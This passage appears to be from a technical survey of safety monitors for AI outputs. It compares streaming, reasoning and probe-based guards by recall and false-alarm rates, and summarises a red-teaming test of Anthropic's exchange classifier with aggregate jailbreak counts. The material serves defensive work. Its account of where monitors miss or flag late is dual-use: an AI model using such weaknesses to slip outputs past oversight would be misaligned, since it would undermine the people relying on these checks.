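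| Size of classifier | Whole-response training, finished responses | Whole-response training, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Most of the drop in performance came from false alarms, since the classifiers still caught 91–99% of the harmful responses. A classifier trained only on finished responses has had no practice with sentences that break off in the middle. It also labels each partial response repeatedly as the text grows, which gives it more chances to make an error.

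Developers training a monitor have to decide how to label unfinished responses. Kavumba and colleagues point out that copying the final label onto every prefix would mark words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they open a harmful response. The monitors in the next table avoid this in different ways.

| Monitor | When it checks | What its developers label for training |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Every token | The nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences |
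| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Every token | The point at which a response becomes unsafe |
| SentGuard | Every sentence | The state of the text so far: safe, uncertain or unsafe |
| StreamGuard | Every token | The average harmfulness of likely continuations |
| NExT-Guard | Every token | Whole responses only |

### Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues needed a label for every word in about 29,000 responses, far too many to label by hand. They had a language model label each sentence, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. This is crude, since "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. But the researchers judged the labels from two subtler methods to be worse, including one that asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

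During training, the monitor has one component that scores each token and another that scores the whole response at its last token. A further term in the training objective links the two. Let *c* be the score for the whole response and *m* the highest score of any token. Training pushes the value

1 − *c* + *c* × *m*

towards 1. If *c* is 0.9 and *m* is only 0.2, the value is 0.28, so the monitor has to raise the score of at least one token or lower the score of the response. In this way the token scores come to reflect how the whole response turns out. The developers then remove the whole-response component and use only the token scores.

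The monitor stops a response after it has flagged *k* tokens. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Waiting for more flagged tokens therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, as in Wald's test.

Li and colleagues report an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, which is close to what whole-response classifiers achieved on finished text. On average, their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, or about 75 words for a harmful response of average length (416 words). Stopping early saves no tokens on harmless responses that raise no alarm, because they run to the end.

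These results look weaker on other data. *PGuard* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.973 on its developers' own collection of responses but averaged 0.782 over eight collections. It also wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A service could hardly cut off one harmless answer in eleven, so a developer would first have to retrain the monitor or change its threshold.

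### SentGuard

A sentence contains more evidence than a token, and its meaning is usually clearer. SentGuard, a monitor with 4 billion parameters, checks the prompt and all the text so far whenever a sentence ends. The service shows each sentence only after it passes. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the checks add only 36 milliseconds to the average response at ordinary speeds.

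Its developers trained it first on complete conversations, then on conversations cut off after different sentences. They cut harmful responses most often around the sentence where harm first appeared, so the training included many examples that ended just before or just after that point. In one test collection, adding the cut-off conversations raised the share of harmful responses it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from flagging more responses overall.

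*SentGuard* also ran several whole-response guards sentence by sentence, and the results support those of Li and colleagues. WildGuard and the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard both had an F1 of about 95% on the finished responses in SentGuard's test collection. When they checked each sentence, they flagged about 45% of the harmless responses at some point. The responses include the model's working notes, which may discuss a dangerous request at length before the model declines it.

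Across five collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught about 70% within two sentences and wrongly flagged 9.3%. SentGuard's false-positive rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because these collections contain many harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, but it would have to be much lower to reach the rates below 1% that most services need.

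### Two versions of Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard appears to allow a direct test of how much accuracy is lost by labelling early, because its streaming and whole-response versions come in the same sizes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes separate classification heads for the prompt and the response in the streaming version. In their tests, Kavumba and colleagues count a response as flagged only when this version labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, so that a single odd token can't stop the response.

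*PGuard* reports an average F1 on responses of 0.866 for the whole-response version and 0.830 for the streaming version. Almost all of the 3.6-point difference comes from two of the eight collections. On Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard test set the scores were 0.924 and 0.803, and on S-Eval they were 0.785 and 0.633. On the other six collections, the averages were 0.870 and 0.867. Early labelling therefore seems to lower F1 very little on some kinds of response and a lot on others, which the overall average does not show.

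On prompts, though, the streaming version scored higher, with an F1 of 0.834 against 0.814 for the other. Both versions receive the complete prompt, so this difference must come from something other than missing text, such as their training or the fact that one writes its verdict in words and the other computes scores. The same factors affect the results on responses, so the 3.6 points don't measure the effect of early labelling alone.

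In *PGuard*'s tests, the streaming version raised fewer false alarms than the whole-response version, even though it makes a judgement at every token. It wrongly flagged 0.45% of the harmless responses in two collections designed to provoke false alarms, compared with 1.63%. Its lower F1 therefore probably comes from missing more harmful responses. However, measurements of the false-alarm rate vary a good deal. For harmless responses to XSTest prompts, *PGuard* reports 0.8% for the streaming version, *SentGuard* 3.8%, and Kavumba and colleagues 4.6%. Developers comparing monitors should therefore use figures from a single paper.

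### StreamGuard

StreamGuard is the forecaster that Kavumba and colleagues built. To label a prefix for training, they have four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard scores the sixteen finished responses for harm, and the average becomes the label:

label for the prefix = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If the continuations of a prefix are harmful 30% of the time and the judge scores them correctly, the label will be about 0.30, even if the response in the training data ended in harm. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the prefix, so it doesn't have to generate continuations when it monitors a live response.

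Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of them before that sentence ended and missed 4.9% altogether. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses in XSTest and Qwen3Guard 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better results did not come from flagging more harmless responses.

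The timing test is lenient because any flag before the unsafe sentence ends counts as in time, even one at the first word. In 91% of the examples, the unsafe sentence is the first in the response, so a forecaster had almost no earlier text to use. All 813 responses are harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything immediately would get a perfect score, and only its XSTest figure would show that it also flags safe responses.

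StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard also have different base models and training data, so comparing them doesn't show that forecasting caused the difference in results. Changing only the label is a better test of how forecasting works. The next table compares labels based on the average, highest and lowest of the continuations' scores.

| Label for the prefix | Flagged in time | Missed | Harmless XSTest responses flagged |
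|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score of any continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training on the highest score teaches the monitor to react if any continuation could be harmful, while training on the lowest teaches it to react only if they all are. Switching from the average to the highest score raises timely flags by 2.5 points and false alarms by 2.3 points. That would be a fair trade among 813 harmful responses and as many harmless ones, but it is a very bad one where harmful responses are rare.

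A forecast also depends on which model will write the continuation. When Kavumba and colleagues used continuations from a Llama model alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses in time and 5.2% of the harmless ones. With continuations from a Qwen model alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. One model may continue a dangerous opening harmlessly more often than another, and the same prefix would then carry a different risk for each. A developer should therefore include continuations from the model being monitored.

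### Flags that come before the harm

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels for individual tokens. The paper argues that a guard model trained on whole responses already has the necessary information in its hidden states, because it has to build up its final verdict as it processes the text. The method extracts this information with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject or idea.

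The developers run a set of safe and unsafe conversations through the model and record the highest value that each feature reaches in each conversation. They then score each feature by how well it separates the two groups:

score = (average in unsafe conversations − average in safe ones) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

They usually keep the 32 features with the highest scores. When a response arrives, the monitor multiplies the current value of each feature by its score, adds the results, and stops the response if the total exceeds a threshold.

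Fang and colleagues then examined when different monitors intervene. They chose 300 responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, and human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in each. The positions of NExT-Guard's first flags were distributed much like those of the first unsafe tokens. Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged many more responses near the beginning, before any unsafe content appeared. The researchers conclude that these two monitors react to isolated keywords and stop responses prematurely.

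But all 300 responses in this test did become unsafe, so the early flags were not false alarms about the response as a whole. A good forecaster would also have flagged them early. Li and colleagues trained their monitor to anticipate later text, so they intended it to flag early. Qwen3Guard's developers aimed to mark the point at which the text becomes unsafe, and by that standard an early flag is an error. However, Kavumba and colleagues note that the position of this point in the training data depends on sampled continuations and a judge's assessment of them, so even this standard is imprecise.

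Whether a monitor's early flags are forecasts or errors can be judged by how often it also flags responses that stay harmless. *PGuard* reports that, on the two collections designed to provoke false alarms, Streaming Content Monitor wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless responses, so some of its early flags are probably errors. Qwen3Guard's rate of 0.45% suggests that most of its early flags are justified, although the higher rates in other papers make this less certain. NExT-Guard, whose timing looked best, wrongly flagged 44%.

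That figure may be unfair to NExT-Guard. Its developers publish no official threshold, so the *PGuard* team had to set one, and they ran it on a general model rather than a guard model. Still, the good results in Fang and colleagues' paper depend heavily on one collection, SafeRLHF. They report an average F1 of 84.3 on responses for NExT-Guard, compared with 75.7 for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. NExT-Guard is 27 points ahead on SafeRLHF, 2 points ahead on Aegis 2.0 and 3 points behind on BeaverTails. *PGuard* reports 0.930 for Qwen3Guard on a collection named SafeRLHF, while Fang and colleagues report 61.7, so the two teams must have prepared the data or the labels differently.

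A matching distribution of positions also doesn't show that NExT-Guard flags the right place in each response, because the distribution could stay the same if it flagged one response too early and another too late. A more informative experiment would cut each response at the token where the monitor first flagged it, have the monitored model write a hundred new continuations from that point, and count the harmful ones. If 95 were harmful, the early flag would be a sound forecast, but if 30 were, the flag would have been correct only because all 300 responses in the test were harmful.

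Early flags may also have little to do with the response. In Li and colleagues' collection, harmful words occur about equally often in every part of a response, but their monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens. Of the harmful responses PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first 10%. A monitor can do this if it detects a dangerous request and an answer that doesn't begin with a refusal.

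### Reading a response without its prompt

A monitor can use the prompt as evidence without waiting, because the prompt is complete before the response begins. In Wald's test, if each response token adds 0.05 nats of evidence, a prompt that supplies 2 nats on average would shorten the expected wait by about 40 tokens, which is roughly half the wait at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The prompt can also determine what a response means. "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" is harmless in a conversation about flour but may be dangerous in one about a drug. A telephone number in a response may be a leak, or the user may have supplied it earlier. The rest of the response may not resolve the ambiguity, so a monitor that reads only the response may be unable to tell which case applies, even after the response is complete.

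But a monitor with access to the prompt can rely on it too much. In Li and colleagues' collection, 99% of the harmful responses and 37% of the harmless ones follow a harmful prompt. A monitor that ignored the response and flagged every harmful prompt would have 99% recall and a 37% false-positive rate there. It would wrongly flag every refusal of a harmful prompt, so a test of an output monitor should include many harmless responses to harmful prompts.

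Anthropic has tested how much seeing the prompt helps a monitor withstand attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of guarding Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system has one monitor that reads the prompt and a smaller one that reads the response without the prompt. The newer system has a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the response together with the prompt, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. The researchers set the thresholds to make each system refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, so neither could do better simply by refusing more.

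People then tried to defeat each system by looking for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted it as a serious failure if a method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail Claude would give without safeguards.

| | Separate monitors for prompt and response | One monitor for both together |
|---|---|---|
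| Queries from people trying to defeat the system | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that got answers to all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such a method | 27 hours | 100 hours |

The exchange classifier failed about half as often per query, but with so few failures, chance could explain the difference. If both systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have 3.7 of the 15 failures on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The time to find a complete method also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single case.

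The systems differed in more than the prompt. The exchange classifier reads the response with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older system uses a smaller model. The larger model makes the new safeguards about 50% more expensive and may account for some of the improvement. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers. To isolate the effect of the prompt, they would have to run the same monitor on the same responses with and without the prompt.

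Even so, there is good reason to expect a benefit from showing the monitor the prompt. An attacker has much more control over the monitor's view when it sees only the response, because the attacker can use the prompt to define what words in the response will mean. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that some harmful responses make no sense without the prompt. Even a very large monitor can't recover the meaning of these responses from their text alone.

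The exchange classifier needed no special training for unfinished responses. The researchers took the monitor they had trained on prompts and kept running it through the response. The activation probes in the same paper did need such training, with a loss that lets a prefix count as harmless until later text changes its meaning. The classifier's success seems to conflict with the poor results Li and colleagues got from running whole-response classifiers on prefixes, but Anthropic set its threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate in the setting where it would use the monitor, while the other tests mostly used the classifier's default threshold.

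Most of the extra computation comes from the model's size rather than the prompt, because a monitor that saves its intermediate results processes the prompt only once and can do so before the response begins. Anthropic later reduced the remaining computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger monitor.

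## Labelling with and without written reasoning

A monitor that has the prompt and the whole response can label the text immediately to save time, or it can first write out its reasoning, called a rationale, and use that to choose a label. Written reasoning helps language models a great deal with mathematics, and several teams have built monitors that always reason before labelling. In most tests so far, reasoning raised a monitor's average accuracy but lowered its recall at the low false-positive rates that services need.

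### Two ways to question the same model

A team at Apple compared the two procedures on the same models, as Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues report in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). For a direct label, the program gives the model the text, the instructions and the first few characters of an answer, so that the next token has to be the label. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program uses two of them:

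score = P("Unsafe") / (P("Unsafe") + P("Safe"))

If these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.24, the score is 0.75. For a reasoned label, the model writes its rationale first. The program then adds the same opening characters and applies the same formula, so the score depends on the rationale as well as the text.

A rationale of *T* tokens adds *T* passes through the model, one after another:

time for a reasoned label ≈ time for a direct label + *T* × time per written token

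Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard at 10.12 seconds per verdict, with about 238 tokens written each time. A 2-billion-parameter guard that wrote nothing took 67.6 milliseconds, about 1/150 as long. On a faster server that generates 80 tokens a second, the rationale would still take about 3 seconds.

Written reasoning takes even more tokens when a monitor checks a response as it streams, because every check needs a new rationale. A monitor that checked a 160-token response at 16 points would write about 3,800 tokens of reasoning, 24 times the length of the response.

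### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Chegini and colleagues tested monitors on two tasks. In the safety task, which used nine datasets, the monitor labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. In the other task, which used six, it decides whether a reference text supports an answer or the answer contains invented facts.

The researchers tested five general models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using instructions but no task-specific training. They also tested three models built to reason before answering, and switched the reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block. Three other models were trained for the task. One was a Llama model that the researchers trained on data from GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes a rationale before labelling the prompt, the response and whether the response is a refusal. The other two were versions of Lynx, which detects invented facts.

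The table gives averages for the reasoning models and the trained ones. Accuracy is the share of correct labels at a threshold of 0.5.

| Task and model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoned | Recall at 1% FPR, direct | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, trained Llama (8B) | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Safety, K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
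| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Invented facts, Lynx (8B) | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Invented facts, Lynx (70B) | 76.4% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| Invented facts, QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Invented facts, K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| Invented facts, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

Including the general models, there are 19 such comparisons. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them and lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19.

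The effect of written reasoning depends on how many false alarms a service can tolerate. With the smaller Lynx model, recall is slightly higher with reasoning once the allowed false-positive rate reaches 5% (60.5%, against 59.0% without), and clearly higher at 15% (77.9% against 71.6%). The trained safety model still does worse with reasoning at 5%, with recall of 46.0% against 62.6% without.

For monitoring outputs, the safety results are less favourable to reasoning than the averages suggest. Five of the nine safety collections contain responses. Reasoning raised the trained Llama model's accuracy on only two of these and lowered its recall at 1% FPR on all five. On the XSTest responses, recall fell from 78% to zero. That collection has only 446 responses, so a few confident false positives are enough to reach the 1% limit.

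### Why confident mistakes cost so much recall

With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the trained Llama model flagged 76.9% of unsafe texts and 15.3% of safe ones, or 769 hits and 153 false alarms in 1,000 texts of each kind. To reach a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until only 10 false alarms remain. This works well if the false alarms have lower scores than the hits. If the scores within the flagged group were in random order, the higher threshold would keep the same fraction of hits as of false alarms. That would leave about 50 hits from the 1,000 unsafe texts, a recall of 5%. The measured recall was 13.8%, which is not far above that.

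Chegini and colleagues found that most scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the label was right or wrong. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong labels tended to have less extreme scores. To see how reasoning changes the scores, the researchers computed the score after each token of the rationale. For one harmless prompt, a general-purpose Llama model's score for "unsafe" rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the rationale went on.

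The average score also rose steadily across the texts that the models wrongly flagged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose texts that ended with a high score, and any score that varies will on average have been lower earlier. Reasoning also corrected many of the same Llama model's mistakes. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, which cut false alarms at the ordinary threshold by more than half, to 453. The remaining false alarms were harder to tell from real hits.

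### Stated confidence and combined scores

An operator who can't see token probabilities can ask the monitor to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety collections. Stated confidence gave an average recall at 1% FPR of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Token probabilities under the same prompt gave 30.6% and 16.8%. Without reasoning, stated confidence had zero recall on all five collections of responses.

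The two kinds of score rank the texts in broadly similar order, but many texts get the same stated number. If the monitor rates 3% of harmless texts "100% certain" to be unsafe, any threshold that flags those texts has a false-positive rate of at least 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

On questions about COVID-19 research, averaging the direct and reasoned scores worked better than using either alone. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. On the safety task, averaging raised recall over direct scoring by at most 1.3 percentage points among the five general models, and lowered it by 3.1 points for the largest Qwen model. The average usually kept the higher accuracy of reasoning, but the monitor still has to write the whole rationale, so a service that needs few false alarms would wait several seconds for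 very little extra recall.

### Could the lost recall be recovered?

The monitor may recognise harm as well as before and have lost only the ability to rank its verdicts. Recalibrating the scores, for instance by turning every 0.99 into 0.80, would not normally restore the ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The monitor would therefore catch the same responses at any given false-positive rate, as Na points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026). An exception is possible if software has rounded the scores, because 0.9996 and 0.9999 may both be stored as 1. A developer should keep the unrounded log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and compare them before concluding that two scores are tied.

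Averaging scores over several rationales could change how responses are ranked. Suppose the model labels one response "unsafe" after all ten rationales and another after nine out of ten. A single rationale would probably give both a score near 1, while the average would separate them. Averaging helps only if rationales for the same text sometimes lead to different verdicts, which happened 2.5% of the time when Na drew two rationales per text.

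The 2.5% disagreement rate leaves more room for improvement than it appears to. If one rationale in ten leads to a different label for a given text, two rationales chosen at random lead to different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An overall rate of 2.5% could therefore mean that labels varied on 14% of texts, perhaps including many of the false alarms. Neither of Na's papers reports recall at a fixed FPR for averaged rationales. Ten rationales would also need ten times the computation of one, although a server could generate them in parallel.

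Changing the prompt recovers part of the recall lost with written reasoning. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with written reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one collection of chatbot prompts, at a 1% false positive rate, though direct scoring without reasoning remained better overall.

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger model would avoid this loss of recall. Reasoning lowered recall by 11 points for the 8-billion-parameter Lynx and by only 3 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But on the safety task, it lowered the recall of the general Qwen models by 12 points at 7 billion parameters, 2 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the loss may be smaller for a guard built on a current model.

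### Tests that change only the rationale

GuardReasoner was trained differently from most direct guards, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples with and without rationales. The average F1 over prompts, responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The accuracy gain that Apple found didn't appear in this smaller model.

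*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* also reports that, at 1% FPR, a reasoning guard had a recall of 10.1% and LeanGuard, a direct classifier with 395 million parameters, had a recall of 44.8%. These figures are close to Apple's 13.8% and 40.0%, but the two guards have different designs, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, provide a second comparison. They took three sizes of GuardReasoner and trained each further, either to give labels directly or to keep writing rationales. On responses, the F1 scores were:

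| Size | Direct labels | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 79.74 | 78.84 |
| 3 billion parameters | 80.03 | 79.34 |
| 8 billion parameters | 79.87 | 80.83 |

Direct labels did better for the two smaller models, but all the differences are less than a point. All three models had learned to reason before this extra training, so the direct versions may have kept some benefit from that earlier learning.

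Na's test with images gave a similar result for responses. The 2-billion-parameter direct guard, ResponseGuard, had an F1 of 77.3, against 76.6 for the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard. On prompts, the reasoning guard led by 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of prompts with images. ResponseGuard is fast enough to check every sentence, and in a streaming test it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they ended. But at the same threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, so its speed alone doesn't make it usable.

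Omitting the rationale doesn't guarantee useful scores either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often guards are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which writes a short verdict without reasoning, made such errors more often than the paper's own guard, even though it was among the most accurate guards in the test. Developers should therefore also measure recall at the intended false-positive rate for guards that don't write out their reasoning.

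### When a rationale is worth the wait

Reasoning should help most when the monitor has to work something out. In FinanceBench, one of Apple's collections, the monitor has to check whether a financial document supports the answer to a question about it. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on this task from 60% to 90%. At a 15% false-positive rate, it raised recall from 30% to 92%, but at a 1% rate, recall rose only from 10% to 16%. Reasoning could therefore be useful in a slow monitor that receives only suspicious outputs, where a higher false-positive rate is tolerable.

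By contrast, a response that gives instructions for a weapon usually contains the evidence for its label in plain words. Na argues that labelling such text takes few intermediate steps, so written reasoning adds little. Reasoning might help more with rules that have several conditions or exceptions, but the standard safety collections contain few tests of such rules.

Reasoning is also useful when a policy is newly written. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, take the policy as part of their input. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that lets OpenAI change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. TechInformed reports that the models were more accurate than gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model from OpenAI, on an internal test covering several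 policies.

The public results don't test this advantage well, because they come from older collections with fixed rules. On ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot prompts, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives an F1 of 79.9 for the 20-billion-parameter version and 79.3 for the 120-billion-parameter version. The general models they are built on scored 75.9 and 76.7. Liu and colleagues report 83.0 on ToxicChat for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, though the two teams may have prepared the test differently.

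OpenAI says that its reasoning models can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better. It suggests that developers consider training such a classifier for more complex risks. If a risk is hard to label but stable, a developer with enough examples may therefore do better with a direct classifier. The case for reasoning is stronger when a policy is too new for anyone to have collected examples.

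A rationale can also help a human reviewer, even if it doesn't improve the label. But it may not give the real reason for the verdict. Na trained a probe on a reasoning guard's hidden states and found the same confidence in "harmful", about 0.67, near the start of the rationale and at the verdict. The label seems to have been set before the guard wrote the argument. This may not hold for every model, since reasoning cleared 705 of the general Llama model's false alarms. GuardReasoner was trained on rationales written to support a known label, which may have taught it to justify a verdict instead of testing it.

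If reviewers need explanations only for some cases, the monitor can give its label first and write the explanation on request, as YuFeng-XGuard does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it took 34 milliseconds to give the label and another 1,159 to write the explanation.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Latent reasoning feeds the hidden state, instead of a written token, back into the model at each step. Each step still takes a full forward pass, but a hidden state can carry more information than one token, so the model may need far fewer steps.

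RealGuard, the monitor in Liu and colleagues' paper, learns to replace written rationales with latent steps in three stages. Its training examples contain rationales about the prompt, the refusal and the response. In the first stage, a latent step replaces the rationale about the prompt, while the model still writes the other two. The second stage also replaces the rationale about the refusal, and the third replaces the one about the response. In use, the model computes the probability that its reasoning should end after each latent step. It stops reasoning when this probability exceeds 0.7, or after six steps, and then writes its labels.

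The table compares guards with 8 billion parameters, plus a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard appears twice, once with "Controversial" text counted as unsafe ("strict") and once with it counted as safe ("loose").

| Monitor | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | Milliseconds per input | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 80.98 | 80.98 | 792 | 269 written tokens |
| CoLaGuard | 79.39 | 81.66 | 58.65 | 6 latent steps |
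| RealGuard | 82.82 | 81.60 | 56.83 | 1.6 latent steps |
| GuardReasoner retrained for direct labels | 81.56 | 79.87 | 67.70 | None |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict | 76.55 | 81.10 | 54.26 | None |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), loose | 83.71 | 78.77 | 54.26 | None |

RealGuard is 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate on both prompts and responses. CoLaGuard, an earlier latent-reasoning guard, always takes six steps. It matches RealGuard on responses but is 3.4 points behind on prompts, and it doesn't label refusals. All these measurements come from RealGuard's developers.

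The times are for batches of eight inputs, and each is probably the batch's total time divided by eight. Otherwise, GuardReasoner would have written about 285 tokens in 0.79 seconds, which is very fast for a model of its size. If the times were divided, a verdict would take about 6.3 seconds from GuardReasoner and 0.45 seconds from RealGuard. RealGuard probably spends most of its time writing about 15 tokens of labels, not running the latent steps.

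The latent steps may not be what causes the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard averages only 1.0 to 1.4 steps on the response collections, which makes long hidden reasoning unlikely. Training on rationales may matter more than the extra computation at inference. However, the steps seem to help in some cases, since the 3-billion-parameter version benefited from up to four steps on one set of harmful prompts.

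A direct guard can come close to these results. With its loose setting for prompts and its strict one for responses, Qwen3Guard gets F1 scores of 83.71 and 81.10, at half the size and in about the same time. Choosing the settings after seeing the test results somewhat inflates these scores. Written reasoning also kept a small lead on 3,095 examples designed to deceive monitors, with an F1 of 93.6 for GuardReasoner and 92.6 for RealGuard at 8 billion parameters.

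Reviewers cannot read latent steps, so RealGuard has a separate 1-billion-parameter model that writes explanations on request in about 245 milliseconds. A language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable. It also accepted 83.8% of the explanations from a version that was given the text but not RealGuard's hidden states, so an acceptable explanation is little evidence of how the monitor reached its label. In one example, a chatbot claimed that "digoxen" (apparently digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose) is not fatal. RealGuard wrongly labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation gave reasons for that label.

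*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes another guard of this type, which also identifies the words that make a prompt unsafe. In six of nine settings, it identified them better than the written-reasoning guard used to train it, so latent reasoning may suit some kinds of extraction too.

Liu and colleagues do not report recall at a fixed false-positive rate for any of these guards. RealGuard inherits GuardReasoner's training, so its scores may be just as extreme. A developer could check this by running RealGuard and the version retrained for direct labels on the same few thousand harmless responses and comparing their scores.

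## Reading the model's own activations instead of running a second model

Every guard model has to process the text itself, even if it writes no reasoning. An activation probe avoids that work by using hidden states that the monitored model has already computed. PGuard, which has versions with and without a memory, is one example, but most probes are simpler.

### From hidden state to score

For a streamed response, a linear probe scores every token separately instead of averaging over the whole text. The weighted sum of the hidden state h, plus the constant b, gives the log-odds z, and the sigmoid function turns z into a score:

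z = w·h + b

score = σ(z)

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with a constant of −3. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives 1.1. Adding the constant makes z −1.9, which gives a score of 0.13. If the next token's hidden state is 5, 1 and −1, the products add up to 4.7, z is 1.7 and the score rises to 0.85.

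The weights come from labelled examples. The simplest method is to average the hidden states of harmful texts, do the same for harmless texts, and subtract the second average from the first. A number in the hidden state that tends to be higher in harmful text then gets a positive weight. Llorente-Saguer did this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each of 12 small models. The average AUROC was 0.975 and the average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6%. Adjusting the weights so that harmful prompts more often scored above harmless ones raised these figures to 0.982 and 79.7%.

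### Arithmetic and delay

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic estimate how much computation a probe saves, using Google's Gemma 3 models as an example. Their probe reads every layer of the monitored model. For the version with 27 billion parameters, they count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, and each number needs one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

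A guard model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as reading the model's own activations.

The figure for the probe is probably too low. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) refers to number 4,916 in a hidden state of the same Gemma model, so each layer's hidden state must contain more than 4,096 numbers. Even if the probe needed twice as many operations as estimated, the guard would still need over 10,000 times as many as the probe.

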